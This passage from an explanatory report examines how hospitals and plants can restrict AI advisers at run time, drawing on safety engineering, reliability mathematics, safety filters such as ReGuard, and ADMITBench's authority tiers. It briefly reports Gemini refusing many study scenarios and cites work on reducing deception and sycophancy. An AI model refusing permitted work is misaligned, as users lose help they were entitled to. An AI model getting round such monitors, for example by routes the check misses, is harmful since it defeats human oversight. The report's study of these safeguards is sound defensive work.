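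The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not explain, ask a question or recommend something in between. All four were small models, and vendors have since released much stronger ones. Park dropped Google's Gemini from the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the scenarios. The comparison between the Llama models covers everything that training added, including the ability to follow instructions, so it does not isolate safety values. The unaligned Llama often chose the two options almost equally often. In one scenario its preference for the cautious option went from 52% to 48%, which counts as a reversal, although chance could easily produce that difference in 50 runs.

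Even so, the study shows that two vendors' models can respond very differently to the same instructions, and a customer would not know this without testing them. It also shows that a single added sentence can reverse a strong default. GPT kept a non-essential data field optional in all 50 neutral runs, but in none of the 50 runs that added a sentence saying competitors had picked the other option.

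Training has already limited a model's advice before a hospital applies its own checks. A hospital's filter can remove or redirect what the model proposes, but it cannot recover a recommendation that the model will not produce. Park gives the hypothetical case of an organisation that must by law allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but whose model cannot endorse those criteria because the vendor trained it against discrimination. The organisation would have to accept the vendor's limit, change vendors or leave the AI out of the decision.

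Park describes the values that vendors build in as neither transparent nor renegotiable. The claim about transparency is too strong for at least one vendor. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and say that the document plays a crucial role in training. A customer can read the document but cannot rewrite it. It also describes intentions, so a hospital cannot learn from it exactly when a given model will decline to recommend a given treatment.

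### Missing facts and missing authority

People who favour runtime restriction often conflate two arguments that support different conclusions. The first is that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. The second is that even a perfectly aligned model would not know every relevant local fact or have the authority to make every local decision.

Better training cannot prevent bad advice that results from missing facts about the current situation. An edoxaban adviser may always do what a conscientious expert would do with the same information, but that information may not include the regulator's suspension of the doctor's licence yesterday. It may also leave out that the hospital ran short of edoxaban this morning and now reserves it for patients who cannot take the alternatives. Without these facts, the system will give bad advice. So will a similar adviser in a chemical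 plant if it receives a normal coolant reading but not a technician's report from an hour ago that the sensor is faulty.

The hospital could put the facts into the model's prompt, and a well-aligned model would take them into account, but somebody has to decide which facts the model needs, keep them current and make sure they are true. If a user types "I am a consultant haematologist", the model cannot confirm that from the sentence alone, whereas the hospital's login system can check the user's identity against the staff register.

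Authority is harder to supply because it doesn't come from knowing more. A hospital lets a newly arrived surgeon perform only the procedures it has approved, even if the surgeon is able to perform others. Similarly, an adviser that would dose every patient correctly has only the authority level the hospital has given it.

Some limits also have no single correct value. A hospital might require a creatinine result from the past six months or from the past twelve, and reasonable clinicians could defend either. The people accountable for the patients should choose, and every ward should then follow the same limit. A model could match its vendor's values perfectly and still use a different limit from the hospital's.

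Still, a perfectly aligned model that received the hospital's policy and a verified record of the user's licence would presumably comply without an outside check. The argument from local facts and authority therefore shows that someone at the hospital has to set limits and supply facts while the system is in use, but not that a separate program has to enforce the limits. The case for separate enforcement depends on the model being unreliable, because a model that follows the policy in 99.75% of cases still breaks it in one case out of 400.

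### When the model's judgement is better than the rule

A capable model with the right context may be better than a crude rule at judging when to withhold a recommendation. The twelve-month rule for edoxaban blocks the dose for a man in stable health whose last kidney test was thirteen months ago, but allows it for a woman who was tested eleven months ago and spent last week in hospital with severe dehydration, which can injure the kidneys. A model that reads the whole record could recognise that her case is more worrying. The rule's author could add a clause about dehydration, but would then need others for different illnesses and for drugs that affect the kidneys.

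Some developers are training models for this kind of judgement. Anthropic's new constitution is meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. Kutasov and colleagues' results support this approach, since examples that included reasons worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone.

Fixing a model's behaviour may also become faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each method trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods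 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. This weakens the objection that retraining is too slow and costly, at least for failures that someone can already measure. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training.

None of these studies compared a model's own judgement with an external rule on the same cases, so it is unclear how often the model would do better. If it often did, that would largely answer the argument from unreliability. It would also partly answer the argument from local facts, because a better model would more often detect that a test is missing and request it. But better judgement would not verify anyone's licence or give the model authority that the hospital had withheld.

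A hospital can use both the model's judgment and the rule, letting the model be more cautious than the rule but never less. The model then holds back the dose for the woman with dehydration, and the rule still applies if the model overlooks an old test. The man in stable health would still have to wait for a test or a pharmacist. Google's medical system g-AMIE also pairs a capable model with a separate guardrail agent.

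Better alignment would, however, make crude restrictions harder to justify. Suppose a check catches every bad recommendation but also wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. If the hospital group's model makes 10,000 recommendations a day and one in a thousand is bad, the check blocks about 100 good recommendations a day to stop ten bad ones, a ratio of ten to one. If training reduces the failure rate to one in 100,000, the check blocks about 1,000 good recommendations for each bad one it stops. The hospital group would need about 300,000 test cases without a failure to show that the rate was that low. If it could show this, it would have good reason to loosen or remove the check. A lower failure rate would not justify giving dosing advice to a doctor with a suspended licence, because the purpose of that restriction is not to catch the model's mistakes.

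## How does safety engineering separate a component from the check on it?

Engineers paired capable components with simpler checks long before language models existed. Those who build aircraft, reactors and secure computers often need components they cannot fully verify, and they have worked out the conditions a check must meet before anyone can rely on it. A check on dosing advice can meet some of these conditions but not all.

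### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified controller, a simple verified one, and logic that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with two sorting programs: a slow one that programmers have proved correct and a fast, complicated one that they cannot. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, then goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the fast program finishes on time and its list is in order, the system outputs that list. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the items. The final list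 is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. But there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to predict the state the machine would be in after the command, and to reject the command if that state might be unstable. Otherwise the system accepts it, so Simplex lets through many imperfect commands as long as the machine stays within its stability margin.

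Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

A hospital could ask a similar question about edoxaban. Giving a patient one tablet tonight and testing their kidneys tomorrow usually leaves time to correct a mistake, but prescribing three months of tablets without a test may not.

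### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have turned this design into general guidance. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations for NASA, defines runtime assurance as monitoring a system while it runs, along with one or more responses the monitor can trigger, such as an alarm, a shutdown or a switch to a backup. Its design has a monitor, a switch, a backup and a part that ensures the monitor and the backup receive trustworthy data.

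The standards organisation ASTM International describes a similar design for drones in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The standard covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aerospace assurance process, including machine learning. The designer sets an outer limit, beyond which the whole system has failed, and an inner limit, at which the monitor switches to a recovery function. If a drone must never fly below 100 metres, for example, the switch might happen at 150. The gap has to be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, switch over and recover.

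ASTM also defines the situations in which the design offers any protection:

coverage = (situations that at least one recovery function can handle) ∩ (situations in which at least one monitor can detect trouble)

The designer must make sure the system operates only where both conditions hold. By this standard, a hospital check would not cover a missing kidney test that it detects on a Sunday night, when no laboratory or pharmacist is available. F3269 also requires exactly one source of output at all times, so a designer cannot block the complex function and put nothing in its place.

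The two documents disagree about whether a good check makes up for poor testing of the component. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which is the evidence engineers gather about a component before it flies. One benefit it lists is that developers can update the complex function after certification with little rework. Brat and Pai say that engineers using runtime assurance must still assure the component itself, because the component and the check can interact in hazardous ways. ASTM partly agrees, telling designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for poor design. Brat and Pai's position seems safer for a hospital, since any gap in the check leaves the patient dependent on the model.

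Brat and Pai also want the monitor to be as independent of the component as possible, and whatever makes the component fail must not disable the monitor. Many hospital checks could not easily meet this requirement. If a laboratory files a blood result under the wrong patient, the model and the check will probably both read that result and accept the dose.

### A check that nobody can get around

Computer security has a version of this separation called the reference monitor, which decides whether a user or program may read or change a file. The idea became influential through Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. Security engineers had found that trying to break into a system could reveal flaws but never show that none remained, so they wanted one component, small enough to analyse completely, to control every access.

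A reference monitor has to meet four requirements, and each has a counterpart in a hospital:

| Requirement | What it would mean for dosing advice | How a hospital could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| **Always invoked** | The check runs on every dose the system shows | The model mentions a dose in a discharge summary, and the software checks only formal recommendations |
| **Impossible to bypass** | The model's output has no other route to the user | A doctor puts the same question to a chatbot on a phone |
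| **Tamper-proof** | Neither the model nor the text it reads can alter the check | The rules are in the model's prompt, alongside text from the patient's record |
| **Small enough to verify** | People can analyse and test the whole check | The check is itself a large language model |

The hospital can meet the first and third requirements with careful software design. It can close other routes within its own systems, but it cannot stop a doctor from using a phone. The last requirement favours simple rules over a second language model, even when that model would catch more errors.

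A reference monitor also has a simpler task than a check on whether a dose is safe. It can decide whether a user may open a file by consulting a list of permissions that someone has already written. No such list can settle every dosing case, because a safe dose depends on the patient.

### What a simple check adds

Suppose two programs each fail on one case in 100, and harm follows only when both fail on the same case. Multiplying the two rates would give one case in 10,000, but experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers cannot assume independent failures. Some cases are harder than others, so a case that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the other. The probability that both fail is

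p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ describe how likely each program is to fail on each kind of case. The covariance measures how far their hard cases coincide, and engineers usually do not know it. If the two programs fail on exactly the same cases, the combined rate is still one in 100.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the problem for one kind of paired system. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler.

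For the simple channel, they replace the usual question, how often it fails, with another: how likely is it to contain any fault that could cause a critical failure? They call a channel "perfect" if it would never have such a failure however long it ran. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen case, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument then goes as follows:

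1. The system is safe if the complex channel succeeds or the simple one is perfect. It can fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. The existence of a fault somewhere in the simple channel gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular case. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

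P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the complex channel fails on one case in 100 and the simple one has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one case in 10,000.

That figure is an average over two possibilities. Suppose one in 100 of the hospital group's 10,000 daily recommendations is bad. There is a 99% chance that the check is perfect and stops every bad recommendation, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect, in which case the bound allows for all 100 getting through. The average is one a day, but the hospital group will most likely see none on a typical day.

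The result holds only if either channel can make the system safe on its own and "perfect" refers to the right safety properties, which may not be the ones in the specification. The proof also treats p_A and p_B as known, but real assessors have only beliefs about them, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. For instance, if the complex channel fails a test, assessors may wonder whether the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements.

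To allow for such shared causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that both channels are useless:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible value for C in a well-designed system. With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. In the hospital example, if the chance of a shared cause were one in 1,000, the bound would rise from one in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Improving the check would then help very little until the hospital dealt with the shared cause, such as the misfiled blood result.

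In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo handle dependent beliefs with a different rule, which Littlewood and Rushby quote as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 100 and 90% confident that p_B is, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 10,000. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

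Evidence for perfection can come from a precise specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure disproves the claim, and the developers must then replace the channel. A rule that compares the date of a creatinine result with today's date could plausibly have a chance of imperfection as low as one in 100. Everyone expects a guardrail built on a language model to make some mistakes, so it could not reach that figure, and the hospital would again have two fallible channels with an unknown covariance.

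The rule's simplicity limits its scope. Suppose outdated kidney tests cause 40 of the 100 bad recommendations a day, and misread diagnoses and missed drug interactions cause the rest. A perfect date rule stops the 40 but not the other 60. The bound applies only to the hazard that the rule was written to detect, so the hospital cannot use it to claim that only one recommendation in 10,000 is bad.

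### When the check causes the emergency

Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a "monitored architecture". In this design, one channel performs the whole function, and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it detects unsafe behaviour. The alarm takes the channel out of use, and something else in the aircraft has to take over. An output restriction on a dosing model works in much the same way, except that the ward staff take over.

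Such a monitor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby bound the combined risk per unit of time:

risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂)

In the first half, which covers missed failures, c₁ is the loss from each one, F_A is the failure rate of the working channel, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures. In the second half, which covers false alarms, c₂ is the loss from each one, P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them, and F_B is its false-alarm rate if it is imperfect. M₁ and M₂ allow for parts that the two channels share, such as sensors.

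They conclude that the two kinds of error call for different levels of evidence. For missed failures, a modest claim about the monitor is enough. Even a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect greatly reduces the risk, because it multiplies a failure rate that is already low. False alarms are a new risk that comes from the monitor alone. To accept it, designers need either a much stronger claim, perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of imperfection, or evidence that a false alarm would do little damage. They can relax the claim if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

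In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a false alarm temporarily blanked their instrument displays. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered the reset that blanked the displays. The monitor had worked exactly as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor if the property it checks is a poor indicator of the danger.

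Suppressing false alarms can also backfire. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The main fuel computers had developed faults and stopped moving fuel between tanks. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both main computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added that condition to prevent false alarms. They think monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have been better, because it would have revealed the problem much earlier, probably with few false alarms.

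A hospital that checks an AI system's advice should put as much work into choosing the property to check as into programming the check. For example, the date of a kidney test is easy to check, but even a recent result may not show how well the kidneys work today.

### The mathematics of a safety filter

Control engineers have a general theory of when a check should step in. A safety filter monitors the actions a controller proposes and substitutes a safe action for any that would lead to failure. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) adapted the theory to language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*.

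The designer first specifies failure, such as hitting an obstacle, and a margin function ℓ(s) that gives the distance to failure in state s. A negative margin means that failure has occurred. The safety value function then gives the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and z is the system's representation of the world, built from its observations so far. The safe set contains every z for which V(z) ≥ 0. When z is outside this set, no policy can prevent failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

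For example, suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car can stop 20 metres short of it, so the value is 20. If the obstacle is 8 metres ahead, the margin is still positive because the car has not hit anything, but the car can no longer stop in time, so the value is negative and the car is outside the safe set.

A filter has three parts:

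- The monitor scores a proposed action a with Q(z, a), the smallest future margin if the system takes that action now and then does its best to stay safe.
- The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q.
- The intervention rule passes the proposed action if Q(z, a) > 0 and otherwise substitutes the fallback's action.

Suppose the controller proposes to keep driving for one more second, which takes the car 10 metres further. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car could still brake after that second and stop 10 metres short of it, so Q is 10 and the filter does nothing. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the car would have 5 metres left and need 10 to stop. Q is −5, so the filter brakes now and the car stops 5 metres short.

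Engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it gives the controller as much freedom as possible while preventing every avoidable failure. A rule that braked whenever an obstacle came within 25 metres would also prevent the collision, but it would interrupt a lot of harmless driving. A least restrictive filter may still need to intervene constantly if the driver is bad. The filter is least restrictive only if it uses the exact value function. A filter that uses an estimate may intervene too often or too late.

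### Teaching a guardrail to recover

The exact function is rarely available for a system that works with text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model (Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters) to estimate Q. They used reinforcement learning in simulators that reported actual outcomes, such as collisions. The resulting model, ReGuard, monitors actions and proposes replacements, and it can protect other models without access to their internals.

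In the first experiment, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. Each model read a description of the scene and chose to steer left, right or straight on. ReGuard's recovery policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering. The success rate was 85.2% for a comparison system with direct access to the car's true position, 39.5% for GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting, and 22.8% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the comparison with untrained models is more outdated than the method.

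ReGuard's monitor erred in a dangerous direction by missing many unsafe actions. It recognised 99% of the actions from which ReGuard's recovery policy could keep the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those from which the policy could not. The researchers explain that the monitor overestimated the policy's ability to recover.

The second experiment used an online shopping cart that had to total less than $50 at checkout, with at most five items removed. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training. The unguarded small Llama models succeeded with four or five.

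The researchers then used ReGuard as a filter on the driving task, letting other models steer until the monitor predicted failure. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, retrained for driving. This version could only detect danger and stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car, and a real car at speed cannot stop instantly. The share of cars that reached the goal was no higher with LlamaGuard than without a guardrail.

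Adding a good recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped. Its monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash in the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard did better because the researchers trained its monitor and recovery policy together, so it intervened while recovery was still possible. A hospital that buys a check from one supplier and plans its fallback separately could have the same problem. For example, a warning that a patient's kidney test is out of date is much less useful after the patient has started the drug.

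### Advice to a simulated driver

In the experiment closest to decision support, the guardrail could only advise the driver, played by a second language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested two driver personas: an ordinary driver with no special instructions about advice, and an "urgent" driver that followed advice only if it sounded very urgent and otherwise did the opposite.

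ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering action, which the researchers had computed from the car's true position, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to take it. One version gave advice at every step, and the other gave advice only when its monitor classified the driver's intended action as unsafe.

| Driver | Source of advice | Reached goal | Failed | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
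| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | None |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, when its monitor flagged danger | 64.2% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary | Untrained small Llama | 82.4% | 16.6% | All |
| Ordinary | ReGuard | 84.9% | 15.1% | All |
| Urgent | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | None |
| Urgent | ReGuard, when its monitor flagged danger | 41.6% | 57.1% | 72.4% |
| Urgent | Untrained small Llama | 42.9% | 56.7% | All |
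| Urgent | ReGuard | 53.3% | 46.5% | All |

With the ordinary driver, selective advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures by more than half. Pandya and colleagues take this as evidence that a guardrail can improve safety even when it acts only through someone else's choices. That is a fair reading for this simulation, but the guardrail gave advice at 62.1% of steps, which is a lot, and advice at every step worked even better.

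Most of the benefit seems to have come from including the correct answer in the prompt. The untrained Llama presumably had that answer too, since far larger models steered badly without it. When the untrained Llama gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 82.4% of runs, and ReGuard's training added only 2.5 percentage points. With the urgent driver, training added 10.4 points, partly because ReGuard had learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. A real doctor who saw capitals on most screens might soon stop noticing them.

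The experiment also differs from an output restriction because its monitor checked the driver's intended action and added advice when that action looked unsafe. A hospital's check evaluates the model's recommendation and withholds it when it looks unsafe, usually with no information about what the doctor intends to do. ReGuard therefore worked more like a drug-interaction alert than a filter on an AI adviser, so the results support filtering advice only indirectly.

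### Where advice differs from control

A safety filter needs a measure of distance to failure. For a car, everyone can agree on metres to the nearest obstacle. For the edoxaban patient, a dose that lowers his risk of stroke raises his risk of bleeding, and doctors can disagree about how to weigh the two. Pandya and colleagues list their method's need for a reliable simulator as a limitation, and no simulator reliably predicts what will happen to this patient after each possible dose. Their guardrail also learns one fixed definition of safety and has no formal guarantee.

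Chemical plants are closer to the aviation case. Engineers can often agree on a maximum reactor temperature and model how fast the temperature will rise if cooling fails, so a check on advice to a plant operator could use something like a real safe set. Medicine also has some firm limits, such as the creatinine clearance below which edoxaban is not recommended. A hospital can build simple checks around such limits, but these checks leave out most clinical judgement.

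The fallback is also harder to verify for a dosing adviser than for an aircraft. Brat and Pai recommend that engineers verify that the fallback is correct and safe from any viable state the system may be in when the monitor invokes it. The Boeing 777's fallback is a second controller with decades of service. A dosing adviser's fallback is typically a message asking the doctor to order a test or call a pharmacist, and whether that is safe depends on how urgent the case is and who is on duty. Giving no recommendation can also harm a patient who needs treatment. A hospital could get closer to Brat and Pai's standard by testing its fallback in the conditions under which it will be needed, for example by measuring how long a pharmacist takes to answer at three in the morning.

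Finally, the advice affects the outcome only through what a person does. Engineers have long designed safety systems that include people, but those systems usually have some physical control over the result. Sha describes a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over the controls to avoid hitting the ground and returns them to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. ASTM, which uses this kind of system as an example, classifies the pilot as the "unassured function".

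A check on advice cannot stop an order, so a hospital that wants a firm limit can put a second check in its prescribing software, which can block the order unless someone overrides it. The second check would also catch a wrong dose that the doctor remembered or found elsewhere, which no restriction on the AI system's output can do.

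## How is it decided whether a particular recommendation is permitted?

Someone must first decide what kinds of recommendation the system may make, which sets its authority level. Checks on each individual recommendation follow, and may cover the evidence behind it, its wording, or the model's uncertainty about it.

### Authority levels

ADMITBench, the framework for evaluating AI advice to chemical plant operators, has three authority levels:

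- An advisory system may explain, set priorities, recommend that someone verify a reading, and suggest escalation. It may not issue instructions to operate the plant.
- A supervised system may also propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve.
- A constrained autonomous system may propose actions of predefined types, within set operating limits.

The level can drop during an incident, for instance if a sensor becomes unreliable, but a claim in the model's output that a stronger action is necessary cannot raise it.

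Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for clinical AI. The edoxaban patient can illustrate them:

| Level | What the system might do for this patient |
|---|---|
| Informational support | Show his kidney results beside the dosing table |
| Advisory decision support | Recommend 60 mg once a day |
| Human-confirmed execution | Prepare a prescription that goes out only if the doctor authorises it |
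| Bounded delegated action | Adjust the dose within set limits after each kidney test, without asking anyone each time |
| Adaptive autonomous management | Run his anticoagulation for months and change the plan as his condition changes |

Both papers number their levels from A0, so "A1" means supervised in ADMITBench and advisory in Liu and Liu's scheme.

Liu and Liu draw one boundary where the system starts preparing orders that software can carry out, and another where a person no longer authorises each case. A doctor still makes the decision after the first boundary is crossed, but may make it less carefully, because signing a prepared prescription takes one click, while writing one gives the doctor another chance to notice that a kidney test is missing.

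This scheme assigns a level to each task and action, so the hospital's model could be advisory for edoxaban but only informational for chemotherapy. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the level vary by patient as well, with the AI acting alone on a subset of cases and supporting a clinician on the rest.

Justifying a higher level takes more than a good test record. In a companion paper on robots and other clinical AI that acts physically, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that competence is necessary but that authority should also depend on how recoverable a failure would be. They consider whether staff would detect the failure, whether staff could interrupt, reverse or compensate for it, and how far the harm could spread. Neither paper tests its scheme in real use.

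Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces levels with a sliding weight α between 0 and 1:

what the organisation does = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference comes from an independently validated process, and α changes with the evidence about the AI's reliability. Blending the AI's recommendation with the reference suits the investment decisions on which Dixon tests the method, because a fund can hold a mixture of two portfolios. It works badly for many medical decisions. If the model recommends 60 mg of edoxaban and the reference is 30 mg, a weight of one half gives 45 mg, which is neither of the recommended doses.

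### One recommendation to a plant operator

Suppose a reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat, and its cooling partly fails. A model with supervised authority correctly diagnoses the loss of cooling and proposes cutting the flow of reactants by 20%. It calculated that figure from the coolant flow reading, but the plant's data mark that flow sensor as suspect.

ADMITBench turns the model's answer into a structured record containing the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence cited, the checks already made, the authority level, the model's confidence and how to reverse the action. Software then evaluates the record in seven tiers.

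| Tier | What it covers | Result for the 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Record integrity | Required fields are present and match the plant's profile | Pass |
| Evidence and state | The readings used are available, current and trustworthy | Fail, because the flow reading is suspect |
| Hazard understanding | The record identifies the danger well enough to justify the action | Pass |
| Admissibility | The action fits the system's authority and the plant's procedures, and someone can reverse it | Pass |
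| Physical consequences | A simulation or a set of rules predicts that the plant stays within safe limits | Pass |
| Usefulness | How the action ranks among permitted ones | Not ranked |
| Traceability | A reviewer can reconstruct the verdict | Recorded for audit |

The first five tiers are hard checks, and failing any one of them makes the recommendation ineligible. If the model had only advisory authority, it would have failed the admissibility tier too. The report gives the first failure and the full list of failures, since one recommendation can have several independent defects.

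In this example, the simulation shows the reactor staying below its temperature limit, so the proposed cut would have worked. But the model chose 20% using an unreliable figure for coolant flow, and if the true flow had been lower, the same cut might have been too small. The plant's profile also fixes how far ahead the simulation must run, so that the system under test cannot pass by choosing a period too short for delayed effects to appear.

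ADMITBench calculates an overall score only for recommendations that pass every hard check. The weights are 0.15 for evidence, 0.15 for hazard understanding, 0.20 for admissibility, 0.30 for physical consequences and 0.20 for usefulness. If every recommendation were scored this way, one with worthless evidence and full marks elsewhere would get 0.85 and outrank an adequate one with 0.8 in every category. Misra and colleagues therefore give no score to a recommendation that fails a hard check, which keeps it out of the ranking.

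A better answer would have asked the operator to verify the coolant flow with a second instrument and alert the shift supervisor. This passes the evidence tier because it does not rely on the suspect reading. ADMITBench counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as full answers because crediting only corrective actions would reward guessing. A model can pass with an incomplete diagnosis if it contains the danger appropriately. In one distillation column case, the system lacks the authority to act, and the required answer is to escalate.

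Caution does not pass automatically, though. The consequence tier includes limits on delay, so "hold" fails if the reactor would overheat while everyone waits.

ADMITBench is an offline test framework, not a live protection layer. Its first release has two plant profiles, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column, both from the same project. Its software always gives the same verdict for the same record, but the quality of that verdict depends on the rules that engineers wrote into the profile. Misra and colleagues list evaluating current models as a next step.

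### Why hard checks should not be averaged

Some systems in use add up their warning signals. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites an introductory example from one vendor's documentation that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. If a message is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password, that signal adds only 0.38 to the sum, so the message gets through if the other two probabilities are low.

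The weights in Zabolotnii's version are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Suppose a hospital used them for an overdue kidney test, an interacting medicine and a very low body weight. The edoxaban patient has only the overdue test, so his total is 0.45. The dose appears on the doctor's screen because the two good findings offset the bad one.

Zabolotnii proves when a weighted sum and a set of hard checks agree. If each signal is either on or off, and each is the only one on in at least one case, the two methods make the same decision in every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which here is 0.25. This is because any one signal is then enough to block the recommendation.

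Zabolotnii then compared the methods on constructed cases in which a coding agent tries to write a file. Of the 63 writes that the policy required the system to block, the weighted sum with the vendor's settings let through 56. Hard checks and a weighted sum tuned in hindsight both let through none.

The hard checks did worse on a second set of cases, which a model from another company wrote from the stated policy without seeing the checks. The checks let through 35 of the 79 faulty writes in this set. Zabolotnii attributed 19 of these to flaws in the test setup or to faults that the checks were never meant to find, which left 16 of 62, or 26%. The tuned weighted sum let through the same cases. Hard checks prevent strength on one signal from offsetting weakness on another, but they can't catch a fault that no signal detects.

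In this design, a check can also return "unknown", which blocks the action just as a failure does. Hospital software that cannot find a kidney test result should therefore hold back the dose rather than skip the check.

### Fixed rules on a structured answer

The twelve-month creatinine rule is a fixed rule, meaning that software compares named fields in the record with written limits. The five rule-based checks that Wu and colleagues put around a clinical model are also fixed rules. A live version of ADMITBench's hard checks would be too, but the simulation would have to finish before the operator needed an answer.

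Koch gives four conditions for enforcing a rule at run time:

- The system can observe the event before it takes effect.
- The rule is definite enough to give an answer.
- People can tolerate the interruption.
- Reviewing the case afterwards would be too late.

The creatinine rule arguably meets all four. "Respect the patient's priorities" fails the second, because no program can determine from a dose and a date whether a recommendation does so. That principle belongs in training, the design of the consultation and the doctor's judgement.

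Fixed rules work best when the model has to answer in a fixed format. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes Guardrails AI, a software tool that lets developers specify the required structure and data types of an output and checks each output against the specification. A mismatch can then count as a failure in itself.

A narrow format also avoids a theoretical limit on guardrails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. For some precisely worded policies, no such algorithm exists, so a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

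The theorem does not apply to a system that can only choose between 60 mg, 30 mg and "no dose yet". If the list of patient conditions is also finite, a table could in principle give the right verdict for each combination of answer and condition. The hard part is then knowing enough medicine to fill in the table.

### Learned classifiers

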